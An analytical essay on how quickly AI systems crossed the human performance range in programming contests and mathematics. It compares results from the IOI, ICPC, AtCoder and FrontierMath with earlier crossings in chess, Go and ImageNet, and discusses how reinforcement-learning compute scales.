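These rounds ran from December 2023 to August 2024, before people could use reasoning models to cheat. Codeforces banned AI tools in rated rounds in September 2024, but it cannot check whether contestants comply, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Some later human ratings may therefore partly reflect AI performance. The IOI and ICPC finals do not have this problem, because contestants compete in person under supervision.

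### Choosing 50 programs out of 10,000

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI, where it had the same ten hours and 50 submissions per problem as the human contestants. Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks, such as the same question with smaller inputs, and a contestant keeps the best score on each subtask from any submission. OpenAI's engineers gave the model each subtask separately and had it write 10,000 programs for each one.

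They then had to choose among these programs without seeing the hidden tests. The model wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether an input obeyed the rules of the problem. The engineers kept 256 inputs that passed at least three-quarters of the checks, ran every candidate on them, and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. As with majority voting, a large cluster is some evidence of a correct answer. They ranked the clusters using a learned score, results on the example tests, and errors on the generated inputs, with a penalty for each program already submitted from a cluster. OpenAI tuned the weights of these factors on problems from earlier IOIs.

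The system submitted programs for the hardest subtasks first. Once it had solved an easier subtask, it could reject programs for a harder one if they gave different answers from that solution on the easier subtask's inputs.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 |
| o1-ioi, live entry | 50 | Clustering and ranking | 213 |
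| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
| o3, later version | 50 | Those with the most test-time compute out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213, which put it in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold cutoff of about 360. The model had written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection method could not find most of them. No contestant gets 10,000 submissions, so the higher score is no evidence of gold-medal ability in a contest. It did foreshadow later progress, since o3 scored more with only 50 submissions per problem.

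o3 did much of the checking itself. For problems where a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that tried every possibility. Such a brute-force program is too slow for the contest's large inputs but easy to get right. o3 ran both programs on small inputs and compared the answers. In OpenAI's example, it used random strings of at most four letters. If the answers differed, it knew that the fast program was probably wrong and could fix it before finishing its answer.

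OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning made the hand-built strategy unnecessary. This seems mostly right, because o3 learned a form of testing that engineers had designed for o1-ioi. But people still chose to sample 1,024 programs and submit the 50 that had taken the most computation. o3 was also tested after the contest was over, although OpenAI says that the training data predates the contest and that a search of the data found none of the problems.

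### Outside tests of public models

Independent researchers measured much lower scores. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 584 problems for *LiveCodeBench Pro* from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online. They defined a problem's rating as the rating of a contestant with an even chance of solving it. They classed problems rated up to 2000 as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard.

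LiveCodeBench Pro reported in June 2025 that none of the models tested had solved any of the hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, solving 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones with one attempt at each. Its estimated rating was 2116, roughly 600 points below the 2719 that OpenAI had reported for o4-mini with multiple attempts and a terminal for running code.

Multiple attempts explain part of the difference. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts per problem at its medium reasoning setting, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They suspect that the remaining 400 points or so come mainly from the terminal. This is plausible because human contestants can run a problem's printed examples before submitting, which a model without a terminal cannot do. In a comparison of 125 failed submissions by o3-mini and 125 by people with similar ratings, o3-mini's programs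 failed those examples 45 more times than the humans' did.

The score of zero on hard problems is more robust, because o4-mini still solved none with up to ten attempts. But it doesn't rule out some ability in the strongest systems. OpenAI's o3 solved its three problems rated above 3000 even though only 3% to 12% of its programs for them were correct. With one attempt per problem, it would usually have failed all three.

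Zheng and colleagues also compared the kinds of mistakes made by o3-mini and humans. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic than the humans did, but 25 fewer in turning an idea into code. Models did well on problems that need standard techniques and badly on those that need one unexpected observation, where reasoning training also helped least. The researchers left open whether chains of thought are inherently limited on such problems or whether models would improve suddenly past some threshold.

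*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from the Chinese company ByteDance, supported the view that the best humans were still far ahead. It argued that weak tests let wrong programs pass, and it used tests that correctly classified more than 30,000 human solutions as right or wrong. o4-mini-high solved 35.5% of the problems and only 8.0% of the hard ones. However, *AetherCode* limited every answer to 32,768 tokens. o4-mini-high had averaged nearly 24,000 tokens per problem on *LiveCodeBench Pro*, so the limit probably cut off some of its attempts at the hardest problems.

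*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reports better results from the same period. It compares models' scores with the medal cutoffs of past IOIs and finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro would have won five bronze medals and one silver. However, the models may have seen the solutions to these old contests.

Scores on *LiveCodeBench Pro* have since risen a lot. LLM Stats lists a rating of 2887 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean about a one in three chance of solving a problem rated 3000. This figure needs some caution because LLM Stats is an aggregator and its page wrongly describes where the problems come from. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.8% for GLM 5.2 in single attempts, based on the researchers' own run of the benchmark, but gives no separate figure for the hard problems.

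*Solvita* (2026) reports ratings of 2700 to 2850 for three models in timed Codeforces simulations, and at least 3000 when the same models worked inside software that organized their attempts. But the simulations used rounds from 2024, whose solutions had been online for well over a year, so live contests are better evidence.

### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in 2025, an OpenAI model led the heuristic division for most of its ten hours. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, narrowly overtook it and won. He posted that humanity had prevailed "for now". According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

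At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, about half the contestants had beaten o1-ioi.

That September an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the remaining one after nine submissions. An Hye-min (안혜민) reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, for the Korean broadcaster SBS, that the best of the 139 university teams, from St Petersburg, solved 11 problems and Google's system solved 10. No university team solved problem C, but both companies' systems did. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for any of these contests.

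An AI system can win one contest without usually being better than the best humans. In December 2025 an agent from the Japanese start-up Sakana AI came first in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 people. It used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and calls to the two models cost about $1,300. One of its ideas, which the problem setters had not expected, was to value machines in a simulated factory as if they were already running. But CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) also reports that the agent ranked only 66th among active users based on its results over several contests. It had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

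The 2026 AtCoder finals were much more one-sided. In the heuristic division, contestants had to place mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20 × 20 stage to produce 100 different levels of light, with at most 200 changes to the layout. The organizers had chosen a problem they expected to suit humans. A human briefly led on the second day, but OpenAI's system finished with about seven times the best human score. That ratio is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the scoring formula. Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

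In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300. One finalist, jiangly, solved problem A before the system did, but no human solved C or E. After two hours, the system had not solved D or E, which Borys Minaiev, an ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, called much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. It solved D after about three hours, and E after nearly six hours and five wrong submissions.

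This result bears on the question Zheng and colleagues left open. Psyho says the problems in AtCoder's algorithm division take a lot of thought but are fairly easy to code. Models from early 2025 did worst on roughly this kind of problem. Minaiev said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

OpenAI sponsored the event, and its system had software that increased the computation per problem. Minaiev said the system had no internet access and that its model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. This makes the result more informative about public models than OpenAI's 2025 IMO result, although a customer might not get the same software or as much computation.

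### NVIDIA at IOI 2026

In August 2026, NVIDIA ran a system on that year's IOI problems before they became public. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, above the gold cutoff of 361.12 and the top human score of 498.27, set by Xu Qiwen of China. Nearly 400 contestants took part, according to Global Times (2026). Ficek and colleagues, who built the system, believe it is the first to outscore every human contestant on a set of IOI problems.

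The researchers documented their system far better than OpenAI has documented its contest systems. They started with a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, that had already gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They collected 22,000 problems from online sites and from 16 families of contests over two decades. GLM 5.2, which was better at such problems, wrote solutions with chains of thought, and the researchers trained Nemotron to imitate them.

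They did no further reinforcement learning on the large model because they could not afford it. In a smaller model, imitating a stronger model had raised the single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning then added less than two points. Without any imitation, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the same model only to 24.9%. At this budget, imitation was clearly more effective than reinforcement learning. But someone had to produce the stronger model first, so this does not show that the field as a whole could have managed without reinforcement learning.

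During the contest, the system worked on each problem in five rounds. In each of the first four, the model wrote up to 200 programs, and software picked 10 that differed as much as possible and submitted them. The prompts for the next round included the judge's score for every subtask and three earlier programs, chosen to keep what already worked and to help with the remaining subtasks. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system ran them on 100 generated inputs and submitted the 10 that ranked highest. Contestants also get 50 submissions per problem and see their scores, so the feedback was fair, but no contestant could write 1,800 programs for a problem.

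The feedback and extra attempts helped a great deal. On the 2025 IOI, where gold required 438.3 points, an earlier version of the large model scored 304 with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gives similar evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which submitted one program at a time and got no feedback. On three past IOI problems, its average scores ranged from 25 to 67 out of 100, while the average contestant scored 37 or 38. GPT-5.5 was ahead only on the oldest problem, perhaps because more solutions to it were online. Contestants had many submissions and GPT-5.5 had one, so the comparison understates what it could do in a contest.

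Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that the competitors did not have equal resources. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors and ran a lower-precision version of the model that generated text 3.7 times as fast. That version scored 52.8% in single attempts at the 2025 problems, compared with 59.4% for the more precise version, but the researchers judged that having more candidate solutions was worth the lower score. Over two five-hour sessions, NVIDIA used at most 7,600 processor-hours, about five times what Nemotron used to write its six proofs for the 2026 IMO.

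Nobody from the IOI supervised the run, so outsiders have to trust that NVIDIA kept to the rules. The margin was also modest. After the contest, the researchers ran their standard method on the same problems five times, and the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.72. The lowest was below Xu's score.

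## How fast the crossing was, compared with earlier ones

AI systems crossed the human range in contest programming in either seven months or more than four years, depending on which results count as the bottom and top of that range, which people set those levels, and how much computation the machine may use. All four choices are debatable and can be made selectively to produce a striking number.

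### Crossing times in the contests

| Task | Low level | High level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | GPT-4o, 11th percentile (May 2024) | Early o3, 99.8th percentile (December 2024) | 7 months |
| Programming contests | GPT-4o, as above | OpenAI's system beats every team at the ICPC finals (September 2025) | 16 months |
| Programming contests | GPT-4o, as above | OpenAI's system wins both AtCoder divisions (2026) | About 26 months |
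| Programming contests | AlphaCode, rated above 72% of recent Codeforces entrants (2022) | OpenAI's system wins both AtCoder divisions (2026) | Over 4 years |
| MATH problems | Minerva, above a doctoral student (2022) | o1, above a three-time IMO gold medallist (September 2024) | About 2 years |
| AIME | o1-preview, above a typical entrant (September 2024) | o4-mini, above the top 1% of entrants (April 2025) | 7 months |
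| Olympiad proofs | Best model in the first USAMO test, 2 points out of 42 (March 2025) | Several systems with 42 points at the IMO (July 2026) | 16 months |
| Olympiad proofs | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points at the IMO (July 2024) | Several systems with 42 points at the IMO (July 2026) | 2 years |

The seven months on Codeforces cover only part of the crossing, because OpenAI placed the early o3 among the top 200 active participants, not at the very top. OpenAI had also only announced the model by then, and Epoch AI lists the release date of o3 as 16 April 2025, 11 months after GPT-4o. For dating the end of the crossing, the AtCoder finals are a better test against the best humans of any age than the ICPC finals, which admit only university students.

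The date the crossing began in programming depends mostly on how much computation is allowed per problem. AlphaCode, which generated up to a million programs per problem, had a higher estimated rating in 2022 than GPT-4o had in 2024, and about the same rating as o1-preview. A chart of ratings therefore shows little change between AlphaCode and o1-preview, even though o1-preview used far fewer programs per problem.

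Machines were therefore well inside the human range by 2022 with unlimited computation, but near the bottom of it in 2024 with one attempt per problem and little computation. The 26-month figure starts from a result that used little computation and ends with one that used extra, by OpenAI's system at AtCoder. The period would be longer if both ends were measured with similar computation, because allowing a lot makes the start earlier and allowing only a little probably makes the end later.

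The mathematics figures also have problems. The human scale for MATH is based on two people. The AIME figure stops at the top 1% of entrants, some of whom get every problem right. The two-year figure for olympiad proofs starts one point below a gold medal, so it leaves out most of the contestants' range. AlphaProof needed up to three days and human translators to reach that starting score.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) argues that AI systems differ so much from one another that no game offers a fair contest between them and people, and that a truly human-level system would have to be close to human in body, mind and social setting. That standard seems stricter than measuring a crossing time requires, since the conditions only need to be the same at both dates, not fair to both sides. Few of the pairs in the table meet even this weaker condition, but "about two years from weak contestant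 to best in the world" is a reasonable summary for both fields.

### Earlier crossings

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is one of several pages that date when a program first matched a beginner at an older task and when one first matched or passed the best people.

| Task | Beginner or untrained level | Top or expert level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
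| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| ImageNet (image classification) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The start date for chess comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a 1957 program at a rating of about 800 but apparently gave no source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts used 1957 partly to err towards a short crossing. For the end date it chose 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and the best human rating was 2851. It rejected 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match does not make a program the stronger player overall. Other choices of dates give crossings of 40 to 56 years, all far longer than the crossing in programming.

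The evidence on Go is thinner. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the start of the crossing from informed guesses by the developer of a successful Go program and by a Go wiki, because early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. At the other end, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games are too few to show who was better, but a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half. This assumes that an advantage over one opponent carries over to another, which is only roughly true. An error there would hardly change the length of a 30-year crossing.

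The start and end dates of the draughts crossing are both open to question. Part of the evidence that Arthur Samuel's 1956 program could play at all is that IBM's share price reportedly rose after a demonstration to shareholders. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates the end of the crossing to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with world champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer.

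Among the long crossings, the one in StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, has the least certain length. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on private conversations with people who write programs to play the original 1998 game. He puts the end at December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who finished about 13th in that year's circuit. But AlphaStar was playing StarCraft II, which came out in 2010, so the crossing within that game took at most eight years. Many observers also complained that AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any person can. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right, though he found the comparison harder than it looks. If the rules limited programs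 to human speed, the end date would probably be later.

The measured length of a crossing can depend heavily on the choice of end date. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years for limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an essentially unbeatable one in 2015. But Polaris, developed at the University of Alberta in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. Ending the crossing with Polaris would shorten it to about ten years.

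Programs crossed the human range much faster in image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures, and from 2010 an annual contest let each program make five guesses at what a picture showed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five staff members and friends tried the task and scored from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, a neural network, passed that median in 2012 with 84.7%. The trained level is the score of one person who had studied the categories and got 94.9% right on a sample of 1,500 images. A Microsoft network passed that score in 2015 with 95.5%.

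Five volunteers and one expert are a poor basis for a human scale, and a more practised expert might have done better. Still, the result holds under some other definitions. Starting from the worst volunteer moves the start to 2011, when the winning entry also scored about 74%, and gives a crossing of four years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* defines beginner level as twice the expert's error rate and superhuman as half of it, which also gives four years, from 2013 to 2017.

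AI crossed the human range on ImageNet in a few years, almost a decade before anyone trained a reasoning model. The ImageNet networks learned from labelled pictures, without reinforcement learning or chain of thought, so the speed of the recent crossings cannot be due to something that only reasoning models have.

The slow part also came at a different stage in ImageNet than in chess. AI Impacts counts more than 14 years from early image classifiers to the level of an untrained person, then three more to expert level. In chess, the first complete program was already about as good as a beginner, so nearly all the work took place within the human range. Bostrom's caption, which says that reaching the village idiot is harder than going the rest of the way, fits ImageNet quite well, but the reverse was true in chess.

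A small gap in performance can also take a long time to close. Automated systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, started just below expert level. They took around ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

### Effort instead of years

The number of years a crossing took depended on how much effort people made as well as how hard the task was. If the speed of an affordable computer doubled every two years, chess programmers in 2006 had machines about 24 million times as fast as those of 1957. They had to wait for most of that increase, while AI companies in 2024 could get a large increase at once by moving processors from one kind of training to another.

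On OpenAI's chart of AIME scores for o1 and o3, the earliest version of o1 shown scored about 25% with roughly one ten-thousandth of o3's computation, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025). A typical entrant solves five of the 15 problems, which is more than that version of o1 did, and o3 scored close to 90% on the 2025 paper. By this measure, going from below a typical entrant to about the level of the top 1% took a 10,000-fold increase in computation. At the chess programmers' rate of one doubling every two years, an increase of that size would take about 27 years.

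This comparison has a serious weakness. OpenAI's presenters did not explain the chart's horizontal axis, and Epoch AI infers that the axis shows only the computation used for reinforcement learning. Pretraining used far more, so the models' total computation grew much less than 10,000-fold. The comparison still shows that a crossing can take only a few years but require a great deal of additional effort.

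Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the initial step from GPT-4o to o1 to a new training method rather than to much more training computation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on this stage of training was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. By his account, the early part of the crossing was cheap because a new idea had just made progress easy, and each later part cost more.

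OpenAI's chart shows o3 using ten times the computation of o1, and o3 came out four months later. At that rate, computation would grow 1,000-fold in a year. Epoch AI argued that such growth could not last long. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a fifth as many as its base model's pretraining, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ in total. That is about 170 times as many, a gap that tenfold growth every four months would close in about nine months. After that, computation for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training computation, which was rising about fourfold a year. The next tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

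The starting figure was probably too high. Epoch AI put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million, but DeepSeek later estimated that the R1-Zero run cost $202,000. A lower starting point would delay the slowdown by a few months but wouldn't change the argument.

Epoch AI also listed reasons why progress might slow sooner. Companies could run out of suitable hard problems, or use much of their computation on experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. But better data or algorithms might keep models improving after the growth in computation slowed. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got impressive scores with less than 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning, under 0.01% of the computation used for its pretraining. But it had first been trained to imitate chains of thought from OpenAI's o3-mini, so that figure is a poor guide to how much computation was needed to reach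 that level for the first time.

A study that appeared that October gives a formula for the returns. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-shaped curves to their training runs:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and R is the share of attempts that succeed. R_0 is the share at the start, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1. It scores 24% at a tenth of C_mid, 40% at C_mid, 56% at ten times C_mid and just under 60% at 100 times. The first two tenfold increases add 16 points each, but the third adds only 3.

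The researchers measured R every 100 training steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. These were the same kind of problems as in training, so the curve does not predict how a model will do in a new type of contest. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover this work, puts the whole study at more than 400,000 processor-hours, about four times the R1-Zero run. It also reports that a larger model matched and then passed an 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. The ceiling therefore depends on the model and training method. A company that reaches it can start again from a better base model, though it has to pay for the pretraining.

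OpenAI's published plots looked like straight lines against the logarithm of computation, with no visible ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' curve is compatible with that, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau typically appears only at far more computation than most researchers can afford. In that paper's own runs, an S-shaped curve and a straight line both fitted almost perfectly. Both also predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the computation used for the fit, while predictions for coding and planning were noisier. A factor of two is much smaller than the tenfold increases at issue, so neither fit can show where the leading companies will reach a ceiling.

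Companies have kept mostly secret how much compute they have used for reinforcement learning (RL) since o3. In *How well does RL scale*, the philosopher Toby Ord tries to infer it from results. He estimates that the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. o3 in turn needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks, one of programming and one of science questions. Ord infers from this that RL compute may have increased another tenfold between o3 and GPT-5, which came out about four months later. OpenAI has not confirmed that figure.

 

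Results up to mid-2026 show no slowdown. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026. That is slightly faster than the average since September 2024, even though Epoch AI had expected growth in computation to slow around this time. Companies may have found more computation than expected, or better base models and methods may have made up for slower growth in computation. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the companies' training budgets.

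### Whether other fields sped up too

AI's rise from weak contestant to champion in two years would matter more if AI were improving as fast at everything else. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do without help, compares fields by the time horizons of models in each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's standard fit, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a one-hour horizon would fail about 65% of two-hour tasks and 77% of four-hour tasks.

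METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies this measure to nine benchmarks. In contest mathematics, science questions and programming, horizons ranged from 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. On a mock AIME, they doubled about every three months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

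Differences in doubling time lead to very different crossing times. A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 3.3 doublings, which is ten months at the AIME rate and five and a half years at Tesla's. Wei estimates that top humans need ten times as long for an IMO problem as for an AIME problem.

The individual figures are rough. METR had no recorded human times for the mock AIME, so it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and adjusted for how often a strong entrant would fail. Many horizons are longer than the longest task in the benchmark. METR also points out that benchmark tasks can be scored with little effort, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It adds that people may build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Both effects would make AI progress look faster and more uniform than it is.

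The choice of human group also matters here. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of someone who already knows the job. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) again found an average doubling time of 196 days for software work since 2019, but doubling has become faster more recently.

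The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, it combines at least four benchmark scores per model, from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

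Epoch AI links the April 2024 change to reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview until five months later. Non-reasoning models also seem to have started improving faster. On Epoch AI's list, they gained 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 8.8 points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. These scores are quite uncertain, and GPT-4.5 may be unusual, but reasoning training probably doesn't explain the whole change.

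The size of the acceleration also depends on how Epoch AI builds the index. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 115 to 130. A different statistical model could stretch or squeeze parts of the scale, which would change how fast progress appears to be.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests four measures. For each one, it fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checks which best predicts later results. The index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score all sped up. For these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.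 It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

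## Research mathematics and professional software

Contestants have a few hours at most to solve a problem, and they know exactly what counts as a solution and that one exists. A mathematician can spend years on a conjecture that turns out to be false. A programmer at a company often has to work out what customers want, change code that dozens of other people wrote, and make sure those people can still maintain it. Some of the work in mathematics and programming is also hard to check. Automatic tests can show whether a program gives the right output, but not whether the next programmer will understand it.

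OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) similarly distinguishes contests from research. It describes ten problems that leading mathematicians set for AI systems in February 2026. Each problem needs a complete argument in a specialised field, and it is hard to know whether the argument is correct without expert review.

### Hard problems with known answers

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems written by mathematicians. As in a contest, the answers are easy to check, and a computer can check them. The hardest problems form Tier 4. When Epoch AI launched this tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, scored 97.6%.

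Between those dates, Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so the early score was probably too low. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% overall would mean only about 9% on the rest.

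Tier 4 is a poor measure of a crossing time because it has no scale of human performance. Each author could solve their own problem, but probably no single mathematician could solve most of the set, because the problems come from so many fields. Every problem also had a known answer, and a model can find the right answer without being able to prove it, as happened when models did well on the AIME and badly on the USAMO.

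### Open problems under a fixed budget

A model can't solve an open problem by matching a known answer. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which announced a separate set of unsolved problems, pointed out that early AI successes on open problems were hard to interpret because nobody could say how much the problems mattered or how hard people had tried to solve them.

Many of those successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996 and left many hundreds of them. Some are central to their fields, while others are easy problems that hardly anyone had tried. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it had found solutions that other people had already published. OpenAI's next major claim was correct. In May 2026 one of its unreleased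 models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Companies can try thousands of problems and announce only the ones they solve, so a few impressive proofs reveal little about how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to measure the success rate in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for difficult problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

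Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours. It could use algebra software and a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, the language that AlphaProof used at the 2024 IMO. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, proving one conjecture and finding a counterexample to the other, in about 15 hours each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none.

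The Lean requirement probably lowers these scores. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in English but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find a proof in the Epoch AI test and still run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean.

Epoch AI also made many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and different software.

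| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although no single success cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at other problems. A contestant never has this expense, because every contest problem has a solution that somebody can find in the time allowed. Repeating attempts at this budget also seems unlikely to have helped much, since GPT-6 Astra solved two problems every time and never solved most of the others.

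Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them by a newer OpenAI model. This is a large change in two months, but the count includes solutions found by anyone at any cost, so it is not comparable with a score of 2 out of 68.

Neither figure shows where AI stands in the human range. A mathematician given 72 hours and these 68 problems would almost certainly solve none, but mathematicians choose their own problems and can spend years on them. The problems are also a biased sample, because people have already solved the ones they find easy. A machine with different strengths would solve some of the rest easily even if it were a worse mathematician overall.

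### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an unreleased system, that such a flow can break down.

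The system consisted of 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to translate it into Lean and check it. If every agent ran for the full 88 hours, the search took 880,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year. A company with enough processors can therefore fit a very long research project into a few days.

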